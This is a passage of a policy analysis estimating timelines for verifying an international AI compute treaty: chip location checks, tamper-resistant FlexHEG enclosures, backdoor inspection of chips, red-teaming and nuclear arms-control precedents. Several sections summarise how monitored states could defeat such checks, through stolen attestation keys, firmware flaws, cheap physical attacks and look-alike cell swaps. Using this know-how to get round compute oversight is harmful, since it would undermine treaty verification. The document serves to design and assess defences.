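The first deadline requires only a mechanism using techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act becomes law, and the Commerce Department may accept periodic audits at the customer's site instead of anything on the chip. The last deadline applies only if Commerce decides that stronger mechanisms are appropriate. The Act would therefore not guarantee that chips carry secure location checks by the end of 2027.

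The committee's text also applies only to chips exported or moved within a foreign country. A treaty between the United States and China would also have to cover the chips in American data centres and those that Chinese firms make for their own market. One provision that might help a treaty lets the Commerce Department record where each exported chip is and who uses it. Rehman regrets that the provision is optional, since the records could later help inspectors find the chips.

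*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is the most detailed recent assessment of these checks. It compares five kinds: inspections in person, by mail and by video, inventory software, and geolocation. Only physical inspection and geolocation by signal delay met all four of its criteria, which were that a method be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. All the others fell short on security. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the report's three authors, explained these findings to Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?*.

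CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the two that passed. Signal delay found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in every scenario. Feldgoise still described serious limitations of the delay method and recommended supplementing it with inspections, especially to follow up suspicious results.

He described the aim as finding and disrupting large smuggling rings, since no enforcement system could stop smuggling entirely. Tracking would give investigators leads and force smugglers to spend money on evasion, though Feldgoise called the exact deterrent effect unknowable. A tracking system that misses a few well-funded cheats can still help investigators, but it would not be enough to verify a compute treaty, which has to catch a well-funded state.

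### Why a government is a different opponent

Scher and Thiergart's estimates for the measures that might work on existing chips all come with doubts about security.

| Measure | Years | Scher and Thiergart's reservation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Licence by firmware update | 1 to 3 | Very unlikely to be secure against states |
| Signal-delay location | 2 to 4 | Unclear whether current keys would survive physical attack |
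| Satellite positioning | 2 to 4 | Easy to fake, and needs an antenna on the chip |
| Location from cell towers and similar signals | 2 to 4 | Needs an antenna, and may be hard to make robust |
| Proof of a chip's identity | 1 to 3 | Current versions may be too weak, so new or modified chips could be needed |
| Confidential computing | 1 to 4 | Current versions may be too weak, so new chips could be needed |

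These doubts are about whether certain keys stay secret and whether the firmware has an exploitable flaw, not about the mathematics of digital signatures. A monitored state would try to steal a key or get the chip to run without the check, and nobody expects it to forge a licence by guessing the signer's key.

Attestation and location checks depend on the chip's own key. A second key signs licences, and whoever holds it can grant unlimited permission. The maker signs firmware with a third key, and whoever holds that one can produce firmware that lacks any licence check but that the chip will still accept as genuine.

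Under a treaty, the monitored state might be able to compel the company that holds the firmware key to sign a special version for government use. Washington might do this with Nvidia, and China would have the same power over its own chip makers. A reciprocal agreement would need both governments to examine each firmware version, and the chips to accept only versions that both had signed. Existing chips accept their maker's signature, so that rule would have to be changed.

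A flaw in the firmware could be worse than a stolen key, because every chip of a model runs the same code. If the verifier keeps a register with a different key for each chip, a state must copy the key from every chip it wants to hide, but a single firmware flaw might let it switch off the check on all of them.

The maker can repair a flaw it knows about, and the verifier can help enforce the repair by refusing to renew the licence of any chip that has not installed it. With 12-day licences, a known flaw would be useful for little more than 12 days. A flaw known only to the monitored state has no such limit, and the state's engineers have good reason to keep it secret.

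CNAS warned in 2024 that commercial versions of these security features are not typically designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. *Battering RAM* (De Meulemeester, Van Bulck et al., 2025) has since defeated the confidential computing features of Intel and AMD server processors with equipment that cost about $50. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al., 2025) did the same to newer Intel and AMD servers for under $1,000. The *TEE.fail* researchers recovered secret attestation keys from Intel machines that still passed as trustworthy, and showed that the stolen keys undermined confidential computing on Nvidia's AI chips, which depends partly on the server's main processor.

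Intel and AMD replied that these products are not meant to stop physical attacks of this kind. That is reasonable for most customers. A bank that rents computing from a large cloud company worries mainly about hackers and dishonest software, and relies on the company to guard its buildings. A treaty verifier has no one to guard the chips for it, and the vendors have in effect confirmed that they did not design these products for treaty verification.

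These results don't show that every AI chip can be attacked cheaply. The keys came from the processors beside the AI chips, and copying a key from the AI chip itself may be much harder. But the researchers worked in universities on small budgets, while the monitored state that Scher and Thiergart consider could spend billions. A sceptic can fairly conclude that no verifier should rely on today's attestation while the monitored state has unsupervised access to the machines. Software alone is unlikely to remove these weaknesses, and Scher and Thiergart estimate that new chips with better security would take at least two years.

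### What one or two years would buy

Avellar, in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, defines near-term measures as ones that governments could put into practice in about a year to enforce export controls. The short time estimates look right for that purpose. By the end of 2027 the United States could plausibly have location checks or audits covering most new exports of advanced chips. A reseller who diverts a shipment would risk a chip reporting the wrong place or not reporting at all. A cloud company has licences, contracts and future supplies to lose, so even a check that an expert could defeat gives it good reason to comply.

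The same software would do much less against a government. Suppose a banned run would normally use all of a state's chips. If the state defeated the licence on 5 per cent of them and hid their work, it could finish the run in 20 times the normal time, well short of the hundredfold delay that Scher and Thiergart want. If it found a flaw that worked on every chip, the licence would not slow it at all. The verifier cannot tell in advance which case it faces, so it should not count a firmware licence on its own towards the hundredfold target.

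The early measures could still save time later. Governments that had spent two years registering chips, issuing licences and arguing over missed location checks would have working procedures when stronger hardware arrived. This work could start at once and produce results in one to three years, but the date when a treaty could withstand a cheating state would still depend on the hardware or the inspectors.

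## How long tamper-resistant hardware takes to design and build

Designers could build protection against government tampering into new AI chips, technicians could fit a FlexHEG beside chips already in use, or inspectors could leave the chips unmodified and monitor them with external devices. Each route needs help from different people and includes some work that extra money can't speed up much.

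The most detailed account of the engineering is Petrie and Aarne (2025), *Part II* of a series on FlexHEGs for the British research agency ARIA. The table compares their estimates with those of Scher and Thiergart, who assume an emergency effort.

| Route | Scher and Thiergart | Petrie and Aarne | What sets the pace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security built into new AI chips | 3 to 5 years | 1 to 4 years to change all leading designs | Chip design and production cycles |
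| FlexHEG beside existing chips | 1 to 2 years to develop a simple version, then a year to produce and fit it | 2 to 4 years if integration goes smoothly | Making the device work in real servers |
| External devices and a trusted cluster | 1 to 3 years for sensors, 1 to 6 for the cluster | No estimate | The cluster and the analysis software |

Security built into the AI chip gives the strongest protection, because an attacker would have to alter signals that never leave the chip. But only the chip's designer can add it, and the designer has trade secrets to protect. Nvidia doesn't publish its design schedule, but Petrie and Aarne cite reports that a major change takes three years from design to rollout. A treaty between the United States and China would need this work from chip designers in both countries, and the added security would protect only chips made afterward.

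A FlexHEG beside the chip avoids most of that wait, because its processor can be slow and simple. Technicians can also add the device any time after the chip leaves the factory, if they can find and access the chip. But an attacker can more easily separate an added part from the chip it guards, so the design relies heavily on the enclosure around both.

### Inside a FlexHEG

Scher and Thiergart list six parts of tamper-resistant hardware: a secure enclosure, a mechanism that disables the chip, a secure processor, control over the AI chip, a way to update the rules, and encrypted communication between devices.

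The enclosure surrounds the AI chip and the secure processor. In one design, the walls contain a fine conducting mesh, and a circuit constantly measures the mesh's electrical resistance. A drill or probe that breaks the mesh changes the reading. Other sensors can detect radiation, lasers, voltage spikes and sudden temperature changes.

Manufacturers have made small security processors tamper-resistant for decades, but AI chips are harder to protect because they produce far more heat. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, about as much as a toaster, and an attacker could try to get in through any opening for air or coolant. Petrie and Aarne consider a thin protective layer between the chip and its cooler, which would have to conduct heat very well. They also consider a larger box that encloses the cooler too, where air could enter through a metal foam that leaves no straight path to the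 chip.

Engineers could design a sealed box for a whole server or rack sooner than one for a single chip, because the larger box doesn't have to fit closely around a particular chip. But a sealed box should stay closed even when a chip fails, because a repair could disguise tampering. If each chip had a 3 per cent chance of needing repair in a year, a sealed server with 8 chips would have a 22 per cent chance of at least one failure that year, and a rack with 72 chips would have an 89 per cent chance. Operators could seal in spare chips, but this works better in some network layouts than in others.

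Unless the agreement relies on inspectors, the device must disable the chip before an attacker can get past the controls. Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to do it:

- Capacitors inside the box could release a destructive voltage into the chip. This suits a retrofit because the chip itself needs no changes.
- The chip could contain thousands of tiny one-way switches that change permanently when the alarm sounds and leave it unable to run. Designers would have to include them from the start.
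- A reactive layer on the chip's surface, which O'Gara and colleagues also discuss, is the most experimental option.

The sensors would need a battery to keep running when the power is off. Another design avoids the battery by deriving the device's secret key from the exact electrical properties of the enclosure wall, a technique called a physically unclonable function. Cutting the wall destroys the key, but measuring the wall can take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks.

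False alarms matter more when a device responds to tampering by destroying the chip. If each device averaged one false alarm in 1,000 years of operation, a site with 100,000 chips would still lose about 100 of them a year. A one-year trial of 1,000 devices would produce only one false alarm on average, so engineers need many devices and a long trial to learn whether the rate is acceptable.

The secure processor checks the rules and signs the results. Petrie and Aarne want it to be able to recompute a small sample of the AI chip's work, which would take roughly 1/192 of the power of an Nvidia Blackwell-generation chip. A processor that modest could have a simple, open design that both governments could examine for backdoors. Scher and Thiergart warn that there is little precedent for a fast processor that rival states both trust. They cite OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, as one of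 the few examples, but it is far slower than AI hardware.

Control over the AI chip is harder to add from outside. Petrie and Aarne favour an interlock, a component that data must pass through to enter or leave the chip. Nvidia's H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes a second with its own memory, so an interlock there would have to be extremely fast. The connection to the wider network carries only about 128 gigabytes a second. They roughly estimate that encrypting all the memory traffic would take work equal to about 11 per cent of the H100's computing power, and encrypting the network traffic about 0.5 per cent.

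They therefore recommend putting the interlock in the network card, which links a server to the rest of the data centre. Owners can replace this card with another company's, as Amazon has done in its version of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. But chips in the same rack also have faster direct links, and a network card can't read the data on them. To get more information, the card would have to read the AI chip's memory over a standard connection, and a sophisticated attacker might be able to fake those readings. In April 2025, Nvidia's confidential computing feature also blocked other companies' devices from reading the memory, so even a retrofit may need the chip designer's help.

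Encrypted links let each device decide which other chips can read its data. They would work roughly as follows:

1. The operator declares which chips will work together.
2. Each device looks up its partners' public keys, or asks an outside authority for permission to contact them.
3. Each device creates a temporary key and sends it, encrypted, to its approved partners only.
4. The partners use that key to read the data that follows.

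A chip outside the approved group could not read the data it received, so the two governments could limit how many chips work on one model.

The interlocks could also count the operations behind a training run. Each interlock would keep a separate total for every chip that had contributed to its data, and would send these totals along with the data. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends the result back. If each chip added the incoming total to its own, A would record 5,000 operations, because its own 2,000 would be counted twice. Keeping separate totals would give the correct figure of 3,000.

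A cheating state could stop training at the limit, save the half-trained model and reload it as though it were new data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that chips accept large amounts of unexplained data only after a delay of about three months. They calculate that, with a limit of 10^26 operations, a run of 10^27 would then take at least 30 months. This is a tenfold slowdown if the run would otherwise have taken three months, but Scher and Thiergart want a hundredfold one. The waiting rule would therefore need to be combined with another measure, such as auditors who check what the incoming data is.

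The governments would also need to change the rules as algorithms improve. Petrie and Aarne propose that a device accept an update only after enough of the agreed parties have signed it, and that each operating licence name the oldest version of the rules that could still run.

### Times for the separate parts

Scher and Thiergart's estimates for the parts overlap a lot. They rate the parts from "high", for those that need no real innovation, to "low", for very difficult ones.

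| Part | Years | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tamper-evident seals, packaging and cameras | 1 to 5 | High |
| Enclosure that disables the chip | 1 to 5 | Medium |
| Secure signing functions on the chip | 1 to 3 | Medium |
| Complete FlexHEG | 2 to 5 | Medium |
| Software that lets a chip run only approved operations | 2 to 5 | Medium |
| Software that blocks particular training operations | 2 to 15 | Low |
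| Sensors for power use or network traffic | 1 to 3 | High |
| Re-running samples of declared work | 1 to 5 | Medium |
| Trusted cluster | 1 to 6 | Medium |

The range of 2 to 15 years is for software that would block backpropagation, the step in which a chip works out how to adjust a model during training. Scher and Thiergart say blocking it may be impossible, because backpropagation uses much the same mathematics as permitted work. Governments can avoid the problem by counting operations or by allowing only approved ones. The time needed for a FlexHEG therefore depends partly on which rule they choose, even with the same hardware.

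### Network taps, power sensors and a trusted cluster

External devices don't require getting inside the chip, but the verifier then has to infer what the chips did from indirect evidence. Baker and colleagues treat network taps and power sensors as separate layers of verification, either of which could eventually be enough on its own.

The verifier can check that the declared work took place by re-running samples of a network tap's recordings on the trusted cluster. The same chips might have done other work at the same time, so the verifier also needs software that can show from the traffic that they ran only the declared job. Baker and colleagues list this software as an unsolved problem. They also say that the strongest versions of the tap need redesigned hardware next to the chip, which would bring back some of the delays of a FlexHEG.

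A power sensor helps detect unreported work. If the declared jobs should have used 60 per cent of a site's electricity and the meters show 90 per cent, the state would need to explain the difference. For this comparison, the verifier needs a good model of how much power each job should take. Baker and colleagues also list this as an open problem, along with detecting code written to fool the re-running test.

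Sensors are a weak check by themselves, because the state controls how its chips behave. Scher and Thiergart give an example in which training uses 40 per cent of a chip's capacity and inference (running a finished model) uses 20 per cent. A state could slow its training until it looked like inference, and the run would take only twice as long. That is too little for a treaty that aims for a hundredfold delay.

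The sensors are quick to make, but producing enough for the millions of chips in use could take many months or a couple of years. The trusted cluster could take much longer because the two governments might insist on new chips for it.

The external route could therefore be the fastest or the slowest of the three. In an emergency, governments would probably accept ordinary chips under heavy guard, because they could do that without waiting for a chip factory.

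### What a crash programme can and cannot shorten

Extra funding helps most where teams can work in parallel. Petrie and Aarne divide FlexHEG development into four projects: the enclosure, the processor, a log of the AI chip's operations, and software that checks the log against the rules. Each project eventually relies on the one before it, but the teams don't have to wait for each other. The logging team can start on a standard programmable network card and leave security until later. The checking team can practise on the records that common AI software already produces. A crash programme could also pay several teams to build competing enclosures and drop the ones that fail.

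The steps in making a new chip must happen in order, so extra staff can't work on them all at once. Engineers must finish the design before a factory can make the chip, and the factory must deliver chips before engineers can find their faults. A serious fault means starting the cycle again. If each cycle took six months, three cycles would take 18 months however many engineers were available.

A programme can save more time by not designing new chips. It could adapt the processor in an existing network card, if the card's maker agreed. It could also use FPGAs, chips that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, so they could correct a fault in the logic by loading a new file. Petrie and Aarne add that FPGAs may be easier to inspect for hidden changes because their structure is more uniform.

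Political priority can also remove delays that money can't. A government could order a chip designer to share the technical details that a FlexHEG team needs, or to let outside devices read a chip's memory. Without such an order, the team might spend months working out what the designer already knows. Under the reference agreement, both governments would have to give these orders to their own companies.

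### Whether 200 experts would be enough

Scher and Thiergart assume that fewer than 200 experts could develop a missing innovation in a year. Petrie and Aarne's staffing estimates can be used to test that assumption.

| Project | Person-years |
| --- | --- |
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2 to 10 |
| Processor, including a review of existing options | 12 to 44 |
| Log of the chip's operations | About 24 |
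| Software that checks the rules | 14 or more |
| Total | 52 to 92 or more |

The total is well under 200 person-years, so the assumption looks reasonable for a tamper-evident FlexHEG. Petrie and Aarne estimate that the whole effort would cost $10 million to $100 million, which is small for a government programme.

The estimate for the enclosure covers only a best effort to adapt existing tamper-evident methods. Petrie and Aarne give no figure for an enclosure that could stop a government willing to break it open. They think national attackers can probably defeat the best enclosures available today. They also think governments with access to classified research may be better able to judge what is feasible. The cost of defeating each device also matters and is unknown. If a banned run needs 10,000 chips, an attack that costs $1 million per chip would cost $10 billion. At $10,000 per chip,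 it would cost $100 million, which a government spending billions on AI could easily afford.

The 200 experts would also need the right skills. A chip designer can't readily replace a specialist in hardware attacks or someone who knows how data centres handle repairs, and the experts who could build an enclosure are also the ones a government would want to test it. Even if enough qualified experts were available, one year of research would not produce a finished device. Scher and Thiergart rate the FlexHEG "medium" but allow 2 to 5 years for it, so most of their estimate is for the engineering and production that follow the research.

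### What has been funded and built

Actual spending has been far below this level, and FlexHEG work had reportedly stalled by early 2026. At $500,000 per person-year, the 2024 grants would pay for only eight of the 52 or more person-years in the roadmap. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that takes detailed power measurements. These measurements are useful evidence about a chip's activity, but the prototype is far from a sealed device that can control the chip.

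Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEGs ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies plan to build between 2025 and 2030. That target now looks out of reach. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends a dedicated public research programme modelled on those of DARPA, the US military's research agency. The paper's argument is largely about trade, since chips that can prove how their owners use them would be safer to export.

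Companies have built some of the pieces for other purposes. IBM and Private Machines sell security devices rated level 4, the highest level in FIPS 140, the US government's standard for such equipment. Nobody has publicly broken these devices, although researchers broke an older IBM model. The devices protect small processors, and an AI chip would need a different enclosure because of its heat. Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are working on software that records how a developer trained a model, but the software relies on the security of existing chips.

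Commercial demand may pay for more of this work. Petrie and Aarne expect AI companies to develop tamper-resistant hardware to stop thieves from stealing their models. A company that buys such protection may want to keep a way to open its own machines, but a treaty device must keep the owner out as well. A commercial enclosure would therefore save development time but still need further work.

### A schedule for the retrofit route

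The schedule below illustrates how the steps fit together in a crash programme. Month 1 is the first month with full funding and political support. The development times are assumptions chosen to match Petrie and Aarne's estimate of 1 to 3 years for a usable enclosure. The final year, for production and installation, is Scher and Thiergart's estimate.

| Step | Can start after | Quick case | Slow case |
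| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hire teams and get technical details from chip makers | Funding | Months 1–3 | Months 1–6 |
| Design and test the enclosure and disabling mechanism | Hiring | Months 4–15 | Months 7–30 |
| Adapt or design the secure processor | Hiring | Months 4–12 | Months 7–24 |
| Write the logging and checking software | Hiring | Months 4–15 | Months 7–30 |
| Integrate the parts in working servers | All three parts | Months 16–21 | Months 31–42 |
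| Produce the devices and fit them | Integration | Months 22–33 | Months 43–54 |

If the programme began in January 2027, it would end in September 2029 in the quick case and June 2031 in the slow case. Both cases assume that production and installation take only a year, and neither includes time for a red team to attack the finished device or for a rival government to accept it.

In the quick case, the processor could be three months late without delaying the whole programme, because the enclosure and the software would not be ready before then. A delay in integration, however, would delay everything after it.

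Integration is also the step most likely to fall behind schedule. Petrie and Aarne call it the main uncertainty in their plan. It is the first time all the parts must work together in a crowded, hot server running real AI jobs, and the first time operators find out whether they can accept boxes they may not open. New AI hardware may also appear during the work. Petrie and Aarne ask for a network card that handles 800 gigabits a second and can be scaled up to 1,600, because no one who has to use the device would want it to slow the newest chips.

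If integration failed, the programme would have to wait for chip designers to build the security in, which would take 1 to 4 years by Petrie and Aarne's estimate. If the designers started only after a failure in month 21, the new designs would be ready between months 33 and 69. If they had started in month 1, the designs would be ready between months 12 and 48. A crash programme should therefore fund both routes from the beginning, even though it may need only one.

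## How long it takes to test the hardware and earn a rival's trust

The retrofit schedule includes no time for a red team to attack the finished device or for a rival government to accept it. These two steps are the best argument that verification will take a decade. Engineers can show that a prototype works by switching it on, but a government will trust the device only after its own experts have tried hard to find flaws in it and failed. Nobody can predict how many attempts and redesigns that will take.

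### What each government needs to believe

A treaty device has to withstand attack by the monitored state and contain no backdoor planted by the other government or its chip makers. If an American firm supplied sealed monitoring boxes for a Chinese data centre, the US government would want to know whether Chinese engineers could open a box, copy its key and close it again without leaving a trace. The Chinese government would want to know whether the box could send Chinese models abroad or shut the site down on a signal from outside. Chinese-made boxes in a Texas data centre would raise the same questions with the roles reversed.

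A security feature that reassures one side can worry the other. If nobody can safely open a box, the monitored state cannot look inside it. If the designers publish everything, Beijing's experts can search for backdoors, but its attackers also learn how the defences work. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some details and keeping others confidential. That may work when a government is checking companies, but a rival state may suspect a backdoor in any detail the other side keeps secret.

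Random sampling removes part of this conflict. The supplier delivers 1,000 boxes, and the monitored state picks 100 at random to take apart and installs the other 900 sealed. If the supplier rigged 50 of the 1,000, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is above 99 per cent. If it rigged only 10, the chance is about 65 per cent. Sampling is therefore good at catching widespread sabotage, provided the examiners can recognise a backdoor when they see one.

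The problem is easier for equipment that the verifier owns and runs, such as the chips in a trusted cluster. Baker and colleagues note that the verifier could buy those chips from suppliers it trusts, or run the same calculation on chips from several suppliers, so that a backdoor planted by one of them would produce a mismatch in the results. There is less research to build on for devices that the monitored state holds. Several of the security experts they interviewed said that the threats under a treaty differ from those they usually study. Under a treaty, the chip's designer, its manufacturer and the cloud company may all be working for the government under inspection.

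### Checking a chip for a backdoor

A backdoor can get into a chip while engineers write the design, while software turns that design into a layout, at the factory, or in the firmware. A thorough check has to cover all of these stages, roughly as follows:

1. The designer discloses the code that describes the circuit, the layout (a map of every transistor and wire) and the firmware.
2. Examiners search the code for hidden functions. For a small design they can also use formal verification, a mathematical proof that the circuit does what its specification says.
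3. They confirm that the layout really implements the code, usually by working backwards from the layout to the circuit.
4. They take finished chips at random, strip them layer by layer, photograph each layer with an electron microscope and compare the pictures with the layout.
5. They read the firmware directly out of the chip's permanent memory, because malicious firmware can give a false account of itself.

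Most published experiments are about the fourth step. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023), one group made small changes to the layouts of four chips, with features from 90 down to 28 nanometres, and another group looked for the changes in microscope images of the manufactured chips. The results were encouraging, except that the second group missed some changes on the 28-nanometre chip. One of the researchers hoped machine learning would eventually catch these, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*.

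*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed the same images with new software that compares the positions of vias, the tiny vertical connections between layers. The software found all of the planted changes, and on three of the four chips it also raised fewer false alarms.

A worse problem for the examiners in the same study was that some standard cells, the building blocks from which designers assemble circuits, looked the same or nearly the same in the images despite having different functions. This happened in all four cell libraries, and most of the pairs were opposites, such as a cell that passes a signal on and a cell that reverses it. Dorschel and colleagues used such a swap to design a backdoor into Ibex, a small open-source processor, that would give an ordinary program powers reserved for the operating system. A single employee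 with access to the design files before they reach the factory could make the swap. Ibex is also the main processor in OpenTitan, one of the few precedents for hardware that rivals might both trust.

A designer can prevent this trick by leaving out the look-alike cells, which the method lists, with little effect on the chip's size or speed. Special microscopy might also tell the cells apart, though it would be expensive to apply across a whole chip. But Dorschel and colleagues assume an honest designer and an attacker who can only swap one standard cell for another. They say no practical defence exists against a factory free to do anything. Under a treaty, both the factory and the designer may answer to the rival government, so a chip that matches its layout perfectly could still have a backdoor in the layout. Baker and colleagues therefore include oversight of manufacturing among the options,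 and treat checking the design as a separate problem.

Leading AI chips would also be harder to check because their features are much finer than those on the chips in these experiments, and Baker and colleagues cite up to 100 layers for a modern chip. Examiners could work faster by stripping many copies at once, each down to a different layer. With 100 layers and five copies per layer, they would destroy 500 chips, worth $15 million at $30,000 each, which a government could afford. They could also examine only the parts that matter. Ansari describes a proposed security block of fewer than 40,000 transistors, compared with 80 billion on an H100. Examiners could study such a small block very closely, but they would still have to show that the rest of the chip depends on it, since a cheating state could include a flawless block that the chip doesn't use.

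Governments could check every device before installing it if the inspection left the chip intact. X-rays can now inspect chips this way at very fine scale. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) describes the technique, and the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* reports a resolution of 4 nanometres. The X-rays came from the Swiss Light Source, a large research machine, so for now the technique can be used to study samples but not to screen a million devices.

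A simple processor made with an older manufacturing process would be much easier to examine, and in Dorschel and colleagues' comparison the smallest process had the most look-alike cells. But it would also be slower, perhaps too slow to recompute samples of the AI chip's work. How long the check takes therefore depends on an early design choice, and a programme with little time should probably accept the slower processor.

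### How a failed test sends the design back

Baker and colleagues propose starting with initial development and pilot programmes, then moving to world-class red teaming, and then to manufacture and adoption. For the red teaming, they suggest an international competition run by NIST, the US standards agency, or attacks by intelligence agencies. They chose this order because the best attackers and the chip factories have little time to spare, and involving them too early would waste it. They don't say how long each step would take.

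The order also limits the cost of a mistake. Engineers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after manufacture. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. External devices would be cheaper to replace, but technicians would still have to return to every site.

When a red team defeats the hardware, the time needed to fix it depends on where the flaw is. Programmers might correct a checking program in weeks. A flaw in the enclosure requires a new enclosure, new heat tests and another red-team attack, because a change that closes one route can open another. A flaw in a custom processor's circuits requires manufacturing the processor again.

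There is no published figure for how often a treaty device would fail, so the table assumes that each attack lasts six months, each repair takes six months or a year, and every attack has the same chance of finding a serious flaw. Testing ends after the first attack that finds none.

| Chance that an attack finds a serious flaw | Repairs take 6 months | Repairs take 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
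| One in two | 18 months on average | 24 months on average |
| Three in four | 42 months on average | 60 months on average |

With these numbers, the work could take nearly the decade the sceptic predicts, even without political delay. The slow retrofit case reaches integration in month 42, and 60 months of testing and a year of production bring the total to nine and a half years. The quick case, with 18 months of testing, takes four and a quarter years.

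The record of commercial security hardware supports the higher failure rate, at least for early rounds. One expert told Baker and colleagues that security researchers had broken every hardware security module they had got hold of (these devices are built to guard cryptographic keys). Products do improve, but it took Apple, one of the world's richest companies, most of a decade to secure the iPhone's start-up protection to its current level. Breaking that protection was common until the mid-2010s, and public methods now work only on phones that have not been updated for years.

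Open contests to choose encryption standards show how late a fatal flaw can appear. NIST opened its contest for a new encryption standard in January 1997 and published the winner, AES, in November 2001. Its contest for encryption that could resist quantum computers ran from December 2016 to August 2024. In 2022, an attack that took about an hour on an ordinary computer broke SIKE, one of the remaining candidates, which researchers had studied in public for almost five years. An open contest also does not guarantee that a rival will adopt the result, since China and Russia both have their own encryption standards.

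Government red teams also have conflicting incentives, because each state both verifies the treaty and is monitored under it. An intelligence agency that finds a flaw can report it, which protects the treaty, or keep it secret in case its own government later wants to cheat. So if Chinese experts report no flaws in a shared device, Washington learns very little. Each side would have to rely on its own red team and on outsiders with a reason to report flaws. Baker and colleagues found that companies rarely pay more than $100,000 for reports of even critical hardware flaws. A treaty body could and should offer many times that.

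### What earlier projects took

Sceptics usually reason from projects that faced a similar problem, and the dates of those projects are long enough to explain their pessimism.

| Project | Start | End | Elapsed | Main cause of delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| British work on verifying warhead disarmament | 1998 | Trust in equipment unsolved in 2020 | 22 years or more | Mixed |
| Seismic monitoring for a complete test ban | 1958 | Treaty opened for signature in 1996 | 38 years | Political |
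| Verifying the 150-kiloton limit on underground tests | 1974 | Limit took legal effect in 1990 | 16 years | Mixed |
| Latest US standard for security modules, FIPS 140-3 | Standard approved in March 2019 | First certificates, around the end of 2022 | Nearly 4 years | Administrative |
| OpenTitan, an open-source security chip | November 2019 | First commercial chip, February 2024 | Just over 4 years | Technical |

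The warhead case is the closest to AI chips. An inspector who wants to confirm that a sealed container holds a nuclear warhead has to measure its radiation, but the raw measurement would reveal how the warhead works. The proposed solution is an information barrier, which the UK government's *UK Arms Control Verification Programme* describes as a device that takes in the measurement, compares it with agreed criteria and shows only pass or fail. Both parties need full confidence in how the device operates, because the inspector fears that the host has rigged it to show "pass" and the host fears that it leaks secrets. A FlexHEG would put two governments in the same position.

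The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such equipment from 1996 to 2002. They made technical progress and then stopped, and neither the United States nor Russia put warhead material under the scheme. Britain began its own programme in the same period. *The Disarmament Laboratory* (Finnish Institute of International Affairs, 2019) describes twenty years of steadily broadening research.

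Britain and Norway, two friendly countries, worked for at least eight years on a barrier far simpler than an AI chip. Britain offered in 2005 to work with other countries, contacted Norway in 2006 and began joint research on the barrier in 2007, according to slides from the UK government (2012). The two countries practised inspections on an imaginary weapon, with Norway playing a nuclear state and Britain its visitor, and then exchanged roles. They designed the barrier's hardware and software together to build shared confidence, according to slides published by JAEA (2016), Japan's Atomic Energy Agency. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), a working paper for that year's Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, reports that work on the barrier had continued throughout 2010–2015.

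Britain and the United States also held joint workshops in 2009 and 2014 on authenticating equipment, which means proving that it is what it is supposed to be. Research on this was still under way when the US Department of Energy (2017) described it. Chambers (2020), in *Non Proliferation Nuclear Forensics*, still listed trust in equipment among the key challenges.

Only part of this was engineering time, because no treaty depended on the barrier and the participants were small research teams with no deadline. Still, two decades of part-time effort did not solve the trust problem. Politics probably determined how long the work took, but the technical problem would likely have taken several years even under pressure.

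Seismic detection looks like the worst precedent, but most of the 38 years it took to reach a full test ban were political, and only roughly a decade was technical. In the summer of 1958, Western and Soviet-bloc scientists meeting in Geneva agreed on a network that could detect underground explosions down to about 5 kilotons. Within months, new American data showed that small explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the scientists had thought. The United States financed a large research programme to deal with the problem, and by about the end of the 1960s seismologists could separate most sizeable explosions from earthquakes. The 1963 treaty left out underground tests partly because Washington wanted seven on-site inspections a year and Moscow offered three. Both governments also wanted to go on testing. Once they changed their minds, negotiations on a full ban ran from January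 1994 to September 1996.

Technical and political problems contributed more evenly to the delay in verifying the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests. Washington and Moscow signed the treaty in 1974, and through the 1980s American officials accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. The two sides disagreed partly because the rock beneath the Soviet test site carries seismic waves more efficiently than the rock beneath Nevada, so an explosion of the same size looked bigger. In 1988 each side measured an explosion at the other's site. This decisive experiment took a few months to prepare, but the political decision to run it took fourteen years. In 1990 the two countries agreed on a verification protocol, and the treaty took effect.

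Commercial certification is a much faster but weaker precedent. Testing laboratories began submitting products under FIPS 140-3 in September 2020, and the first certificates followed about two years later. Since then, vendors have often waited a year or more for government review after their laboratory finished testing, a delay that extra reviewers could shorten. The laboratories check products against published requirements, but they do not attack them with a state's resources or look for backdoors that vendors were ordered to install. Baker and colleagues mention an Intel security chip that a graduate student with a laptop broke in 2020 despite its high certification. Two to four years is therefore a plausible minimum for certifying a new kind of device, but certification would not earn a rival's trust.

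### The optimists' reply

Optimists answer that almost none of these projects had the emergency priority that Scher and Thiergart assume. They think a better comparison is arms control after leaders had decided to act. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles that Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987 allowed American inspectors to look inside large containers leaving a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk. An X-ray scanner was working at the gate by early 1990, little more than two years later, though the two sides argued over its use. It helped that the inspectors had a simple question to answer and stood next to the machine.

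Governments that made this a priority could also overlap the pilot, red-teaming and manufacturing. Red teams could attack each component as soon as it exists. Governments could start production before testing ends, as they did with Covid-19 vaccines, and accept that they may have to scrap the output. They could pay for two separate designs. If each has a 50 per cent chance of surviving its first serious attack, and their flaws are unrelated, there is a 75 per cent chance that at least one survives. Designs that copy the same security processor would lose much of that benefit.

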